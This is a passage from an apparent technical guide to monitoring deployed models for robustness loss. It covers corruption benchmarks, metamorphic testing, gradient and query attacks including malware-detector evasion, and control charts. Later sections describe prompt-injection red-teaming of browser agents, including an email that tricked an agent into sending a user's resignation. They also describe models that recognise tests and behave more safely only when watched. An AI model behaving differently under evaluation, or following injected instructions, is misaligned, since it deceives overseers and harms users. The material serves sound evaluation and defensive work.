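ResNet-50, a later network, had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. But its error rate on clean images was also much lower, at 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. A second version of the metric subtracts each model's clean error rate from its corrupted error rates before dividing by AlexNet's result. ResNet-50 scored 105% on this version, so corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images.

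The reference model doesn't have to be AlexNet. Saxena and colleagues use Gemma-3-12B, one of the weakest models they test, as the reference on MMBench. For monitoring, the natural reference is the release version of the deployed model. In the fog example, the error rates at severities 1 to 5 add up to 69 points at release and 119 in September, so the corruption error for fog is 119/69, or 172%.

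The mean can hide a result like that. If the other 14 corruptions stayed at 100%, the mean would be only about 105%, so an operator should keep a separate curve for each corruption. The mean also depends on which corruptions are in the set. According to *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), two corruptions overlap when models that resist one tend to resist the other, and a benchmark with many overlapping corruptions gives too much weight to one kind of robustness.

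Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed a metric that needs no labels. They made sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes slightly from one frame to the next, for instance by tilting or getting brighter. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is

$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac1{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big]$$

When the images changed gradually in scale, the ResNet-18 network changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, or nearly five times in 30 steps.

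### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers had the idea behind these label-free checks long before anyone applied it to neural networks. To test a program, they normally need an oracle, some way of telling whether an output is correct, and for many programs none exists. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a way round this in 1998, called metamorphic testing. Instead of checking one output, the tester checks whether several outputs have the right relation to each other. Cho and colleagues write a metamorphic relation as

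$$\mathcal R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)\Rightarrow\mathcal R_o\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big)$$

If the inputs satisfy a relation $\mathcal R_i$, the outputs must satisfy a relation $\mathcal R_o$. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same result for $x$ and $-x$, so a tester can find a bug by comparing the two results, without knowing the correct square. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that testers need to define a relation only once to apply it to millions of unlabeled inputs. It also reports that Meta, NASA and Google have used the method.

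A test can also require the output to change in a particular way. Adding a negation to a statement should change whether it follows from a text, and adding praise to a review should make its sentiment score more positive. An operator should include some tests like these to catch a model that always gives the same answer, which would pass every test that requires equal outputs.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks and used 36 of them to run about 561,000 tests on three models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The models violated a relation in 18% of tests on average. In one violation, GPT-4 classified a statement as neither following from a text nor contradicting it, but after a paraphrase it classified the statement as following from the text.

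Comparing the results with labels showed that the method flagged only about a quarter of the tests in which the model answered the original input incorrectly. In about 10% of all tests, the original answer was wrong and the outputs violated the relation, while in another 27% the original answer was wrong but the outputs satisfied it. About 11% of tests violated the relation even though the original answer was correct. Many of these were errors on the altered input, which a labeled test of the original inputs would have missed.

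### How current models respond

Language models still lose accuracy when their inputs contain small surface errors. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level changes included typos and split words. Padding put spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, and added context included personas and emotional phrases. For each type, the table shows the accuracy loss from the most harmful perturbation, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

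| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the first two models. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy but made it only slightly more robust. Its average loss from three word-level perturbations fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

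Romanou and colleagues found that the effect of increasing severity depended on the perturbation. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added more typos. Extra spaces and blank lines had small, irregular effects, while quotation marks caused sharper drops once there were many of them. Combining two perturbations usually did more damage than either alone. For one Qwen model, the loss reached about 45% and depended on which perturbation came first. An operator who tests only one perturbation at a time could therefore underestimate the effect of input that contains several at once.

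*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a French benchmark, found smaller losses in accuracy than *Brittlebench*. Yu and colleagues removed apostrophes or accents, or replaced letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard, at low and high intensity. The high version kept all the low version's edits and added more. Across six open models, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points at high intensity. Typos did the most harm, lowering accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points when they affected a tenth of the words. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because *Brittlebench* counts only the worst perturbation in each group. Yu and colleagues also left numbers and other essential words unchanged.

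When an answer went from right to wrong, the model had usually given its top two options similar probabilities on the original question. Confidence didn't always fall when accuracy did. When Qwen3-14B was between 40% and 50% confident, its average confidence was about 46% on both original and heavily edited questions, but its accuracy was 50.9% on the originals and 33.6% on the edited ones. A passive estimate based on confidence would have missed that drop. However, the mismatch was limited to part of the confidence range, and the model's overall calibration hardly changed.

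Running the input through a grammar and spelling checker before giving it to the language model recovered 0.2 to 0.9 points at high intensity. If the deployed model includes such a checker, testing the language model alone would make typos look slightly more harmful than they are.

*LANTERN* (2026) tested small open models on noisy questions and found that the effect of noise depends on both the model and the dataset, with some scores rising slightly under noise. An operator therefore needs a baseline for the particular model and task, because one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

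How bad a corrupted image looks to a person is a poor predictor of how much it harms a model's performance. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models with 133 combinations of corruption and severity. On MMBench, averaged over nine of the models, severe darkening lowered the score by 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which makes a picture look as if it is behind frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. Glass blur did less harm at higher severities. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and from stretching parts of the image. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such distortions disturb the small patches into which these models divide a picture, while darkening leaves the patches' structure intact.

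Because harm doesn't always increase with severity, an operator should compare each point on the curve with its own baseline. Testing only the highest severity would have missed the worst effect of glass blur. Many services also resize images automatically, so a new version of the resizing software could by itself cause the damage seen with resampling.

An operator cannot infer a model's robustness from its accuracy on clean inputs. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 visual corruptions in which the two were only weakly correlated.

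### Realism, meaning and training on the test

Simulated damage may not resemble real damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich's simulated fog ignores distance, so a near object gets as much fog as a far one. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists a later, more realistic collection with three-dimensional fog, low-light noise and video compression errors. Simulated rewording of text has a similar problem. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases by a language model may do little harm because they standardise the wording, which could make questions easier than real users' versions.

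Unlike a benchmark designer, an operator eventually receives real damaged inputs and can check its simulations against them. The haulage company could label the first hundred foggy photographs of the autumn and check whether accuracy on them matches the simulated curve. It could also set the number of typos in its tests by counting typos in real messages. Until an operator makes such a comparison, a steeper curve is a good reason to investigate but an unreliable way to predict an exact error rate.

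A perturbation can also change the correct answer. Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty edit, such as a "misspelling" that turned "capital" into "apitpul". In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), putting synonyms into students' answers reduced a language model's reliability as a grader more than adding typos did. In some cases the new word had changed the meaning, so the model may have been right to change the grade. Saxena and colleagues found that turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, but the correct answer also changes if a question asks what is above the table.

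Checking a sample of the edits reduces this problem. According to a language model judge, Tran's formatting and padding changes always kept the meaning, while word-level changes kept it 74% of the time. Romanou and colleagues checked only whether an edit left the correct answer and the information needed to find it intact, which it did in 99.8% of cases. This narrower check is the right one for monitoring, since an edit can shift the tone of a message without affecting the correct answer.

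Comparison with a baseline also helps. If 5% of the edits are faulty and the operator uses the same edits every month, the faulty ones add roughly the same amount to every curve. The comparison is imperfect because, when a faulty edit changes an input's meaning, a better model may correctly change its answer where its predecessor did not. Its share of changed answers would then rise despite the improvement.

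A model that has trained on the test corruptions will look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged such training, and cited earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. They also supplied four extra corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens, for developers to use while building a model, so that the main 15 remained a fair test.

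The temptation to train on the test perturbations is stronger in monitoring, because if a model's performance drops steeply as simulated fog thickens, the obvious fix is to train it on simulated fog. That may well make the model better in fog, but its results on simulated fog will no longer represent its robustness to weather in general. The operator can keep some perturbations, such as snow and spatter, out of training and check whether performance on those improves too. Customers of a hosted model usually can't find out what it was trained on, so they are better off writing some perturbations of their own and keeping them private.

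## Active monitoring with simulated attacks

Simulated fog changes a photograph in the same way whichever classifier sees it. An attacker looks for the change that does the most harm to one particular model, so an operator who wants to estimate worst-case risk has to run the same kind of search. For each input $x_i$, an attack algorithm $A$ tries permitted perturbations on the current model $f_t$ and returns the most damaging version it finds. The operator then averages the losses:

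$$\hat W_t=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_t(A(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

If the search finds nothing harmful, $A$ returns the original input.

### The threat model

The estimate means little unless the operator states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *REPLICANT*, the attacker wants a detector to classify a malicious Android app as harmless, and may only add code taken from harmless apps. This keeps the malicious behaviour intact and ensures that the altered app could exist. An attack that directly edited the detector's list of features might produce a list that no working app has.

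A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its confidence scores. The black-box attacker in *REPLICANT* learns only whether the detector classified an app as malicious or benign. The study uses white-box attacks to measure how much a defence helps, because an attacker with less access may fail for lack of information even when the model is weak. An operator has full access to its own model, so it can do the same. A black-box test still helps estimate what outsiders could achieve today.

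### Gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, is the simplest white-box attack on a classifier. The gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each part of the input. The attack moves every part by the maximum permitted amount, $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

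A linear classifier shows why tiny changes can add up. Suppose it multiplies each of 3,000 pixel values by a weight, adds the results, and answers correctly whenever the total is above zero. The attack lowers the total by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$. If the weights average 0.01 in size and $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, the total drops by 0.9, even though no pixel has changed by more than 3% of the brightness range.

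For a linear classifier, this single step is the worst permitted change. In a deep network the gradient itself changes as the input moves, so a large step can miss the most harmful spot. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ returns any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. With a limit of 8/255, ten steps of 2/255 could change a pixel by 20/255 in one direction, but $\Pi$ limits the change to 8/255. Testers often start the search from several random points and keep the worst result. The extra steps explain why Mądry and colleagues' twenty-step attack lowered accuracy more than their single-step attack on the same classifier.

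### Attacks that only send queries

An attacker who can see the model's scores, but not its gradient, can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the score changes. For an image with 3,000 values, this takes thousands of queries per step, so practical versions estimate only part of the gradient at a time. Random search is simpler. For example, EvadeDroid, an attack on malware detectors, adds a random piece of harmless code and keeps it only if the detector's score drops.

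*REPLICANT* needs only the detector's final label. It first trains on a surrogate, a detector the attacker built from other data, and learns a policy for choosing which code to add and when to submit the app to the real target. Across 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, the policy got an average of 78.8% of malicious apps past the target within twenty queries. Simply submitting apps that had fooled the surrogate got 43.3% through.

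Researchers used to pick their own attacks, which made results hard to compare and weak defences look strong. In 2020, Croce and Hein combined three gradient attacks and one query-only attack into a standard suite, AutoAttack, which the RobustBench benchmark adopted. A suite like this counts an input as a failure if any of its attacks succeeds. Passing it doesn't show how a model would perform against kinds of perturbation it doesn't include.

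### Attack success rate

For a classifier, the attack success rate should count an attempt only if the model handled the input correctly beforehand:

$$\hat a=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1[f(x_i)=y_i]\;\mathbf 1[f(A(x_i))\neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[f(x_i)=y_i]}$$

Suppose a detector catches 800 of 1,000 malicious apps, and an attack then gets 200 of those 800 through. The attack's success rate is 25%. Dividing by all 1,000 apps instead would give 20%. Also counting the 200 apps that the detector had already missed would raise that to 40%, which is the worst-case error estimate for malware. An operator should publish the detector's ordinary error rate alongside the success rate so readers can convert between these figures.

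Evaluators can combine an attack's monthly success rates by averaging them or by pooling the counts across months. If an attack gets 2 of 2 detected apps past the detector in one month and 49 of 98 in the next, the monthly rates average 75%, but the pooled rate is 51%. Pooling is steadier when the detector catches very few apps in some months, but it gives those months less weight, even though the detector may be performing poorly in them.

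### Lower bounds and certificates

Attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case error for the sample. A certificate, which is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the model's correct answer to a particular input, adds an upper bound. If $C$ is the share of inputs with such a proof, then

$$\hat W\le W\le 1-C$$

If attacks cause errors on 35% of the sample and certificates cover another 50%, the worst-case error on the sample is between 35% and 50%. The remaining 15% of inputs survived every attack tried, but nobody has proved them safe.

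The linear classifier's robustness on an image is easy to certify. If its total for the image is above $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, no permitted change can bring that total below zero. Proofs for deep networks are much harder, but designers can sometimes build the guarantee into the model.

*More Is Never Less* proposes MalSets, a detector built this way. It converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position. Adding a feature can raise these values but never lower them. The last layer multiplies them by weights that can't be negative, so the malware score can't fall either. An attacker therefore can't get a detected app through by adding harmless code.

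The guarantee follows from the model's structure, so it survives every retraining that keeps the structure. An operator who trusts the proof has no need to keep attacking the detector with added code, except to check that the software implements the design correctly. But the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who removes malicious features or tampers with the training data. It also costs accuracy, because harmless features can no longer count in an app's favour. On ordinary apps, MalSets has an F1 score of 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for a version without the restriction. (F1 combines precision and recall.)

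### Fixed and refreshed attacks

An operator can compare robustness over time by running the same attack every month, but the attack becomes less relevant as real attackers develop new methods. Updating the attack keeps it relevant, but a higher success rate may then mean a stronger attack, a weaker model or both.

Running both attacks on both the release version and the current one solves this problem. For example, the success rates might be as follows.

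| | Release version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack from release | 10% | 12% |
| This month's attack | 25% | 40% |

If the operator ran only the old attack, they would see the rate rise by two points and probably ignore it. If they ran only the newest attack each month, they would see the rate rise from 10% to 40% and might blame the update for the whole increase. The bottom row shows that the current version is 15 points more vulnerable to the best attack available. The other 15 points reflect vulnerability that already existed at release, so the baseline should have been at least 25%.

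The comparison is fair only if testers put the same amount of search into attacking each version. If they tuned an attack for months on the current version and then tried it once on the old one, the old one would look more robust than it is.

An operator should save the attack algorithm and its settings as well as the inputs it produced, because stored inputs can fail against a retrained model. *REPLICANT* gives some idea of the difference. When the surrogate and the target had the same design but came from different training periods, the learned policy succeeded 96.6% of the time, while apps prepared on the surrogate succeeded 59.4% of the time.

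The inputs can also affect an attack's success rate. *REPLICANT*'s average success rate was 70.0% on malware from the same period as the training data, 89.4% on malware from two years later and 95.4% on malware from three years later. An operator who attacks only this month's inputs could mistake the effect of a change in the inputs for damage from an update. Attacking a fixed sample as well would distinguish the two causes.

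An attack that never changes can still reveal a serious loss of robustness. The study hardened detectors by training them on attacked apps (adversarial training), then tested them over three years with the same white-box attacks. The attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time if the detectors were never retrained, but 19.4% of the time if they were retrained each month on 400 new apps labeled by analysts. This retraining also raised the F1 score over time from 29.5% to 47.9%, so an operator who tracked only ordinary errors would have seen a large improvement. Including attacked apps in the monthly retraining kept the attack success rate at 0.6%, with an F1 score of 49.0%.

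The 0.1% figure was probably too low. In a separate test, a white-box attacker trained against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time. In the experiment on growing toolsets, detectors hardened against half of the tools let through 8.7% of attacks when the attacker had the same half, and 91.3% when the attacker had all the tools.

### Thirty months of attacks on malware detectors

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro's *More Is Never Less* comes closest to a real monitoring programme. They trained malware detectors on Android apps from 2021 and retrained each one every month on the 400 new apps it was least certain about.

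The study compares three settings: no attacks (clean), attacks whose modified apps stay out of the training data (no feedback), and attacks whose modified apps can enter it (feedback). An attacker can add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to an app. In the feedback setting, the attacker modifies all malware from January 2022 onward.

For the setting without feedback, the study summarises the monthly success rates $a_1,\dots,a_N$ by the area under their curve. The usual formula joins neighbouring months with straight lines and divides by the length of the period:

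$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac1{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{a_k+a_{k+1}}{2}$$

Monthly rates of 10%, 20% and 60% give 27.5%. The feedback setting uses the pooled rate because some detectors caught only a few malicious apps a month. The table shows results for the white-box attack, in percent.

| Detector | F1, clean | Success, no feedback | Success, with feedback | F1, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, a linear model | 30.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
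| Random forest | 38.3 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 7.5 |
| RAMDA, designed to resist attacks | 36.3 | 64.4 | 36.2 | 25.2 |
| DRMD, trained by reinforcement | 43.6 | 100.0 | 26.0 | 32.3 |
| MalSets without the restriction | 48.1 | 96.5 | 24.5 | 36.7 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.4 |

The white-box attack almost always succeeded against the detector that was most accurate on ordinary apps. Retraining on modified apps helped some detectors a lot but did not help Drebin. In another version of the feedback setting, the attacker kept adding code until the detector's confidence was high enough that analysts would be unlikely to check the app. This raised the attack's success rate against one neural network, HCC, from 82.9% to 90.9%, but lowered it against DRMD from 26.0% to 20.7%.

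The choice of attack mattered as much as the choice of detector. Against DeepDrebin, another neural network, the white-box attack succeeded 100.0% of the time and EvadeDroid 99.4%. AdvDroidZero, a more elaborate query-guided attack, succeeded only 30.2% of the time, while adding random pieces of code with no knowledge of the detector succeeded 49.5% of the time. An operator who tested only with AdvDroidZero would have badly underestimated the risk.

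The averages imply that most detectors' robustness changed little, if at all, from month to month. Nine of the twelve existing detectors had an average rate of 100.0% under the white-box attack without feedback, so their monthly rates must have been at or very near 100% throughout. MalSets and the other detectors with the same kind of guarantee stayed at zero. The study gives no monthly rates for detectors in between, such as RAMDA, and an average can't show the direction of change. A rate that climbed steadily from 0 to 100% would have the same average as one that stayed at 50%. The margins of error published with the averages describe differences between training runs, not between months.

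With a success rate of 100%, an operator also can't tell if the detector gets worse, because the rate can't go any higher. The operator could limit the attacker to, say, five pieces of code instead of 100, or record how many pieces each successful attack needed.

### Tolerances for new attacks

When somebody publishes a new attack, an operator needs time to respond. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, use a definition that allows for this, called continual adaptive robustness. Let $K(t)$ be the set of attacks that the defender knows about at time $t$. The model's loss is its average loss when each input gets the most damaging of these attacks:

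$$L(f_t,t)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{A\in K(t)}\ell\big(f_t(A(x)),y\big)\Big]$$

Normally this loss must not exceed a limit $\delta_{\text{known}}$. A looser limit, $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$, applies for a grace period $\Delta t$ after the defender discovers a new attack. For example, an operator might normally tolerate a 40% error rate under attack, but allow 60% for two weeks after a discovery.

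If the model and the inputs stay the same, this loss cannot fall as the list of attacks grows, because it is the maximum over that list. So the model will eventually need an update if people keep finding effective attacks. Dai and colleagues found that training a model on a new attack can weaken its resistance to old ones, so a monitor has to rerun the old attacks after each update. During training, they add a penalty when attacks move the model's raw scores far from their original values. On a sequence of attacks that included changes to pixels, shapes and colours, the penalty improved accuracy under the worst of three attacks by 5.48%.

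Measurement starts when the defender learns of an attack. An attack that outsiders keep secret doesn't count towards the loss, however often they use it, so an operator who never searches for attacks could satisfy the definition with a very vulnerable model.

*RADEP* (Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar loop into a defence against model extraction, in which an attacker sends many queries to a hosted model and trains a copy on the answers. The system periodically simulates attacks, including the two gradient attacks described above, and records their success rate and how many legitimate queries it wrongly flags. It adds successful attacks to the training data. If the success rate exceeds a set tolerance, it also adjusts the thresholds for flagging suspicious queries. The description of the loop does not specify the tolerance or the interval between simulations.

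The metric also fits the purpose poorly, because the simulated attacks are designed to make the model answer wrongly, while an extraction attacker wants answers good enough to copy. A model could become harder to fool and remain just as easy to copy. In one test, on handwritten digits, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the attacker's copy from 91.2% to 88.9%. In another, on pictures of clothes, it raised the copy's accuracy from 81.4% to 82.5%.

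Training on the test attacks causes the same problem as training on simulated fog. After adversarial training with an older white-box attack, a random forest let through only 7.8% of attacks of that kind, but 77.4% of the attacks from *REPLICANT*. An operator should therefore keep at least one strong attack out of training.

### Automated red-teaming of language models

For language models, people usually call simulated attacks red-teaming. A major focus is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's request.

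OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repeated cycle of attack and repair for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a language model to write prompt injections. Before choosing an attack, the model can test it in a simulator that returns the agent's reasoning and actions. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning. In one example, an email planted in a user's inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to their boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

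After the search found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released both. It also uses techniques it has seen from real attackers in this cycle. But it published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

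Anthropic has published results from simulated attacks on its browser extension, Claude for Chrome. The attacker tried and combined many known techniques against four models, each with no safeguards, with the old safeguards and with improved ones. Testing every combination of model and safeguards separates the effect of one from the effect of the other.

Rates for other Claude models show how much the conditions matter. The Decoder reports how two successive models compared on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports how safeguards affected Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and in a separate article covers Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface.

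| Change | Attempts | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 replaced by Opus 5 | 15 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Safeguards added to Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Safeguards added to Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

Only the two rates within a row are comparable. Without safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, compared with 78.6% after 200 attempts. For browser agents, The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If the true rate were 1%, such a test would have about a 27% chance of finding none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines how much weight such evidence deserves when failures are rare.

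A newer model isn't necessarily more robust to every kind of attack. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. These tests also measure particular releases, so they don't show whether robustness changes between releases, when a developer may revise the instructions or safeguards around a model.

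### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of success rates are unsound. For chatbots, the rate usually counts attack *goals*, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, and an attacker may make many attempts at each goal. If one attempt at goal $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, and attempts are independent, the success rate over $n$ goals with $K$ attempts each is

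$$a_K=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^K\big]$$

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method selected the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, while the second got only one response, so we can't tell from the scores alone which method is better.

Even with the same number of attempts, a single-attempt success rate can hide a change. Suppose attacks on a chatbot always succeed for 20 of 100 goals and never for the other 80. After an update, each attempt has a 20% chance of success on every goal. The single-attempt rate is 20% in both cases, but the success rate within 50 attempts rises from 20% to nearly 100%.

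Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Llama 2 models when they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The attack success rate for a single attempt stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for 49 attempts rose with temperature. An operator should therefore measure both rates and record the temperature.

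Errors by the judge, usually another model that decides whether an attack succeeded, can also create a false trend. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose half of all attacks succeed both before and after an update. With a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, the measured rate is 46%. If the updated model phrases its refusals differently and the judge's rates become 90% and 30%, the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, so checking its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

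This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. To guard against such errors, the operator can have people label a sample of answers from each version of the model and use those labels to correct the measured rates.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model might recognise a simulated attack as a test and behave more carefully than it would in real use. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish evaluations from ordinary use much better than chance. If a model recognises a share $q$ of the tests and resists every attack in those, the attacks' measured success rate is $(1-q)$ times the real one. With a real rate of 10%, an update that raised $q$ from 20% to 60% would lower the measured rate from 8% to 4%, even though real attacks would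 succeed as often as before.

A model may recognize a simulated attack if the test inbox holds only three emails and mentions an obviously invented company. Testers can remove such clues by inserting attacks into copies of real sessions, after removing personal details and disconnecting the copies from live accounts. They can then run a classifier two-sample test, which trains a classifier to distinguish the test sessions from live ones. If the classifier does this easily, the model may be able to as well. If it can't, that is only mildly reassuring, because a large language model may notice differences that the classifier misses.

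Developers can also read a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Another method is to suppress the internal signals associated with recognising tests, which requires access that customers of a hosted model don't have. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

The software around a model can also treat tests differently from real attacks. For example, Chakraborty and colleagues' defence adds noise to the model's answers when queries look suspicious. A test that bypasses this defence measures only the model. If the defence has already flagged the tester's account, the answers may be noisier than a new attacker would get. Simulated attacks should therefore take the same route as outside traffic and come from accounts with no special status.

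An operator can also check the test environment by taking an attack found in live traffic and repeating it there against the same version of the model. If an attack that worked in 5 of 100 live sessions fails in all 1,000 simulated ones, something about the test environment is making the model look safer than it is.

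## Telling degradation from chance

If simulated attacks succeed 8% of the time one week and 9% the next, the model may have become less robust, or a few more attacks may have worked by luck. Error rates, shares of changed answers and distances between windows of data also vary by chance. To base an alarm on any of these metrics, an operator needs a baseline, an estimate of chance variation, a tolerance and a rule for raising the alarm.

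### Six weeks of simulated attacks

Suppose an operator runs about 500 simulated attacks a week against a chatbot, and 8% of them succeeded at release. If the attacks are independent and the model stays the same, the weekly rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08\times 0.92}{500}}\approx 0.012,$$

or about 1.2 percentage points.

The classic decision rule is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to IEEE's *Control charts*. It plots a metric over time, with limits three standard errors above and below the baseline, and a point outside the limits triggers an alarm. The software guide *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)* uses the same limits by default for proportions. Here the upper limit is 11.6%. The operator can ignore the lower limit because a fall in attack success isn't degradation.

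Over the next six weeks the rates are 9, 11, 10.5, 11.5, 11.4 and 11.5%. None exceeds the 11.6% limit, so the Shewhart chart raises no alarm. Yet the last five are all at least two standard errors above the baseline, which would almost never happen by chance. The chart does not detect this because it compares each week with the limit separately.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward from week to week:

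$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+x_t-k)$$

Here $x_t$ is this week's rate and $k$ is a reference value somewhat above the baseline. The operator raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a run of good weeks from hiding a later rise. The calculation below uses $k = 10\%$ and $h = 5$ points.

| Week | Success rate | Rate minus 10% | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | −1.0 | 0 |
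| 2 | 11.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 11.5% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 11.4% | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 11.5% | 1.5 | 5.9 |

The CUSUM passes its limit in week six. It was last at zero in week one, so the rise probably began in week two. The average rate since then is 10 + 5.9/5, or about 11.2%.

The Shewhart chart's failure to signal in these five weeks was somewhat unlucky. With a true rate of 11.2%, each week would have about a 36% chance of crossing the limit, so all five would stay below it only about one time in nine.

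Both charts treat the 8% baseline as exact. If it came from a single week of 500 attacks, the difference between two weeks would have a standard error of 1.7 points, and the Shewhart limit would have to be about 13.1%. If it came from 5,000 attacks at release, the limit would be 11.8%. The formula also assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently. If the 500 attacks are ten attempts at each of 50 goals, attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, so the weekly rate would vary more than the formula predicts.

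The three-sigma limit works badly for rare failures. With a baseline of 0.2%, an operator would expect one success in 500 attacks. Four successes would cross the limit, and that would happen by chance about once a year.

### Run length and detection delay

A chart's average run length is the expected number of samples before it raises an alarm. According to SAS documentation, it should be long while the process is on target and short after a shift. For a Shewhart chart with independent points, Ontario Tech University gives the formula $1/p$, where $p$ is the chance that a point falls outside the limits. Course notes from Auburn University put $p$ at 0.0027 for three-sigma limits and normally distributed data, so the average run length without a shift is about 370 samples. If a shift is already present when the chart starts, the average run length is the expected detection delay.

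The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares charts with limits on both sides. Its CUSUM has a reference value half a standard error from the baseline and a limit of five standard errors. Its fading average is exponentially weighted, like those operators also use for error rates, and gives the newest value a weight of 0.2. The table shows average run lengths in samples, which would be weeks in the attack example.

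| Shift, in standard errors | Shewhart chart | CUSUM | Fading average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

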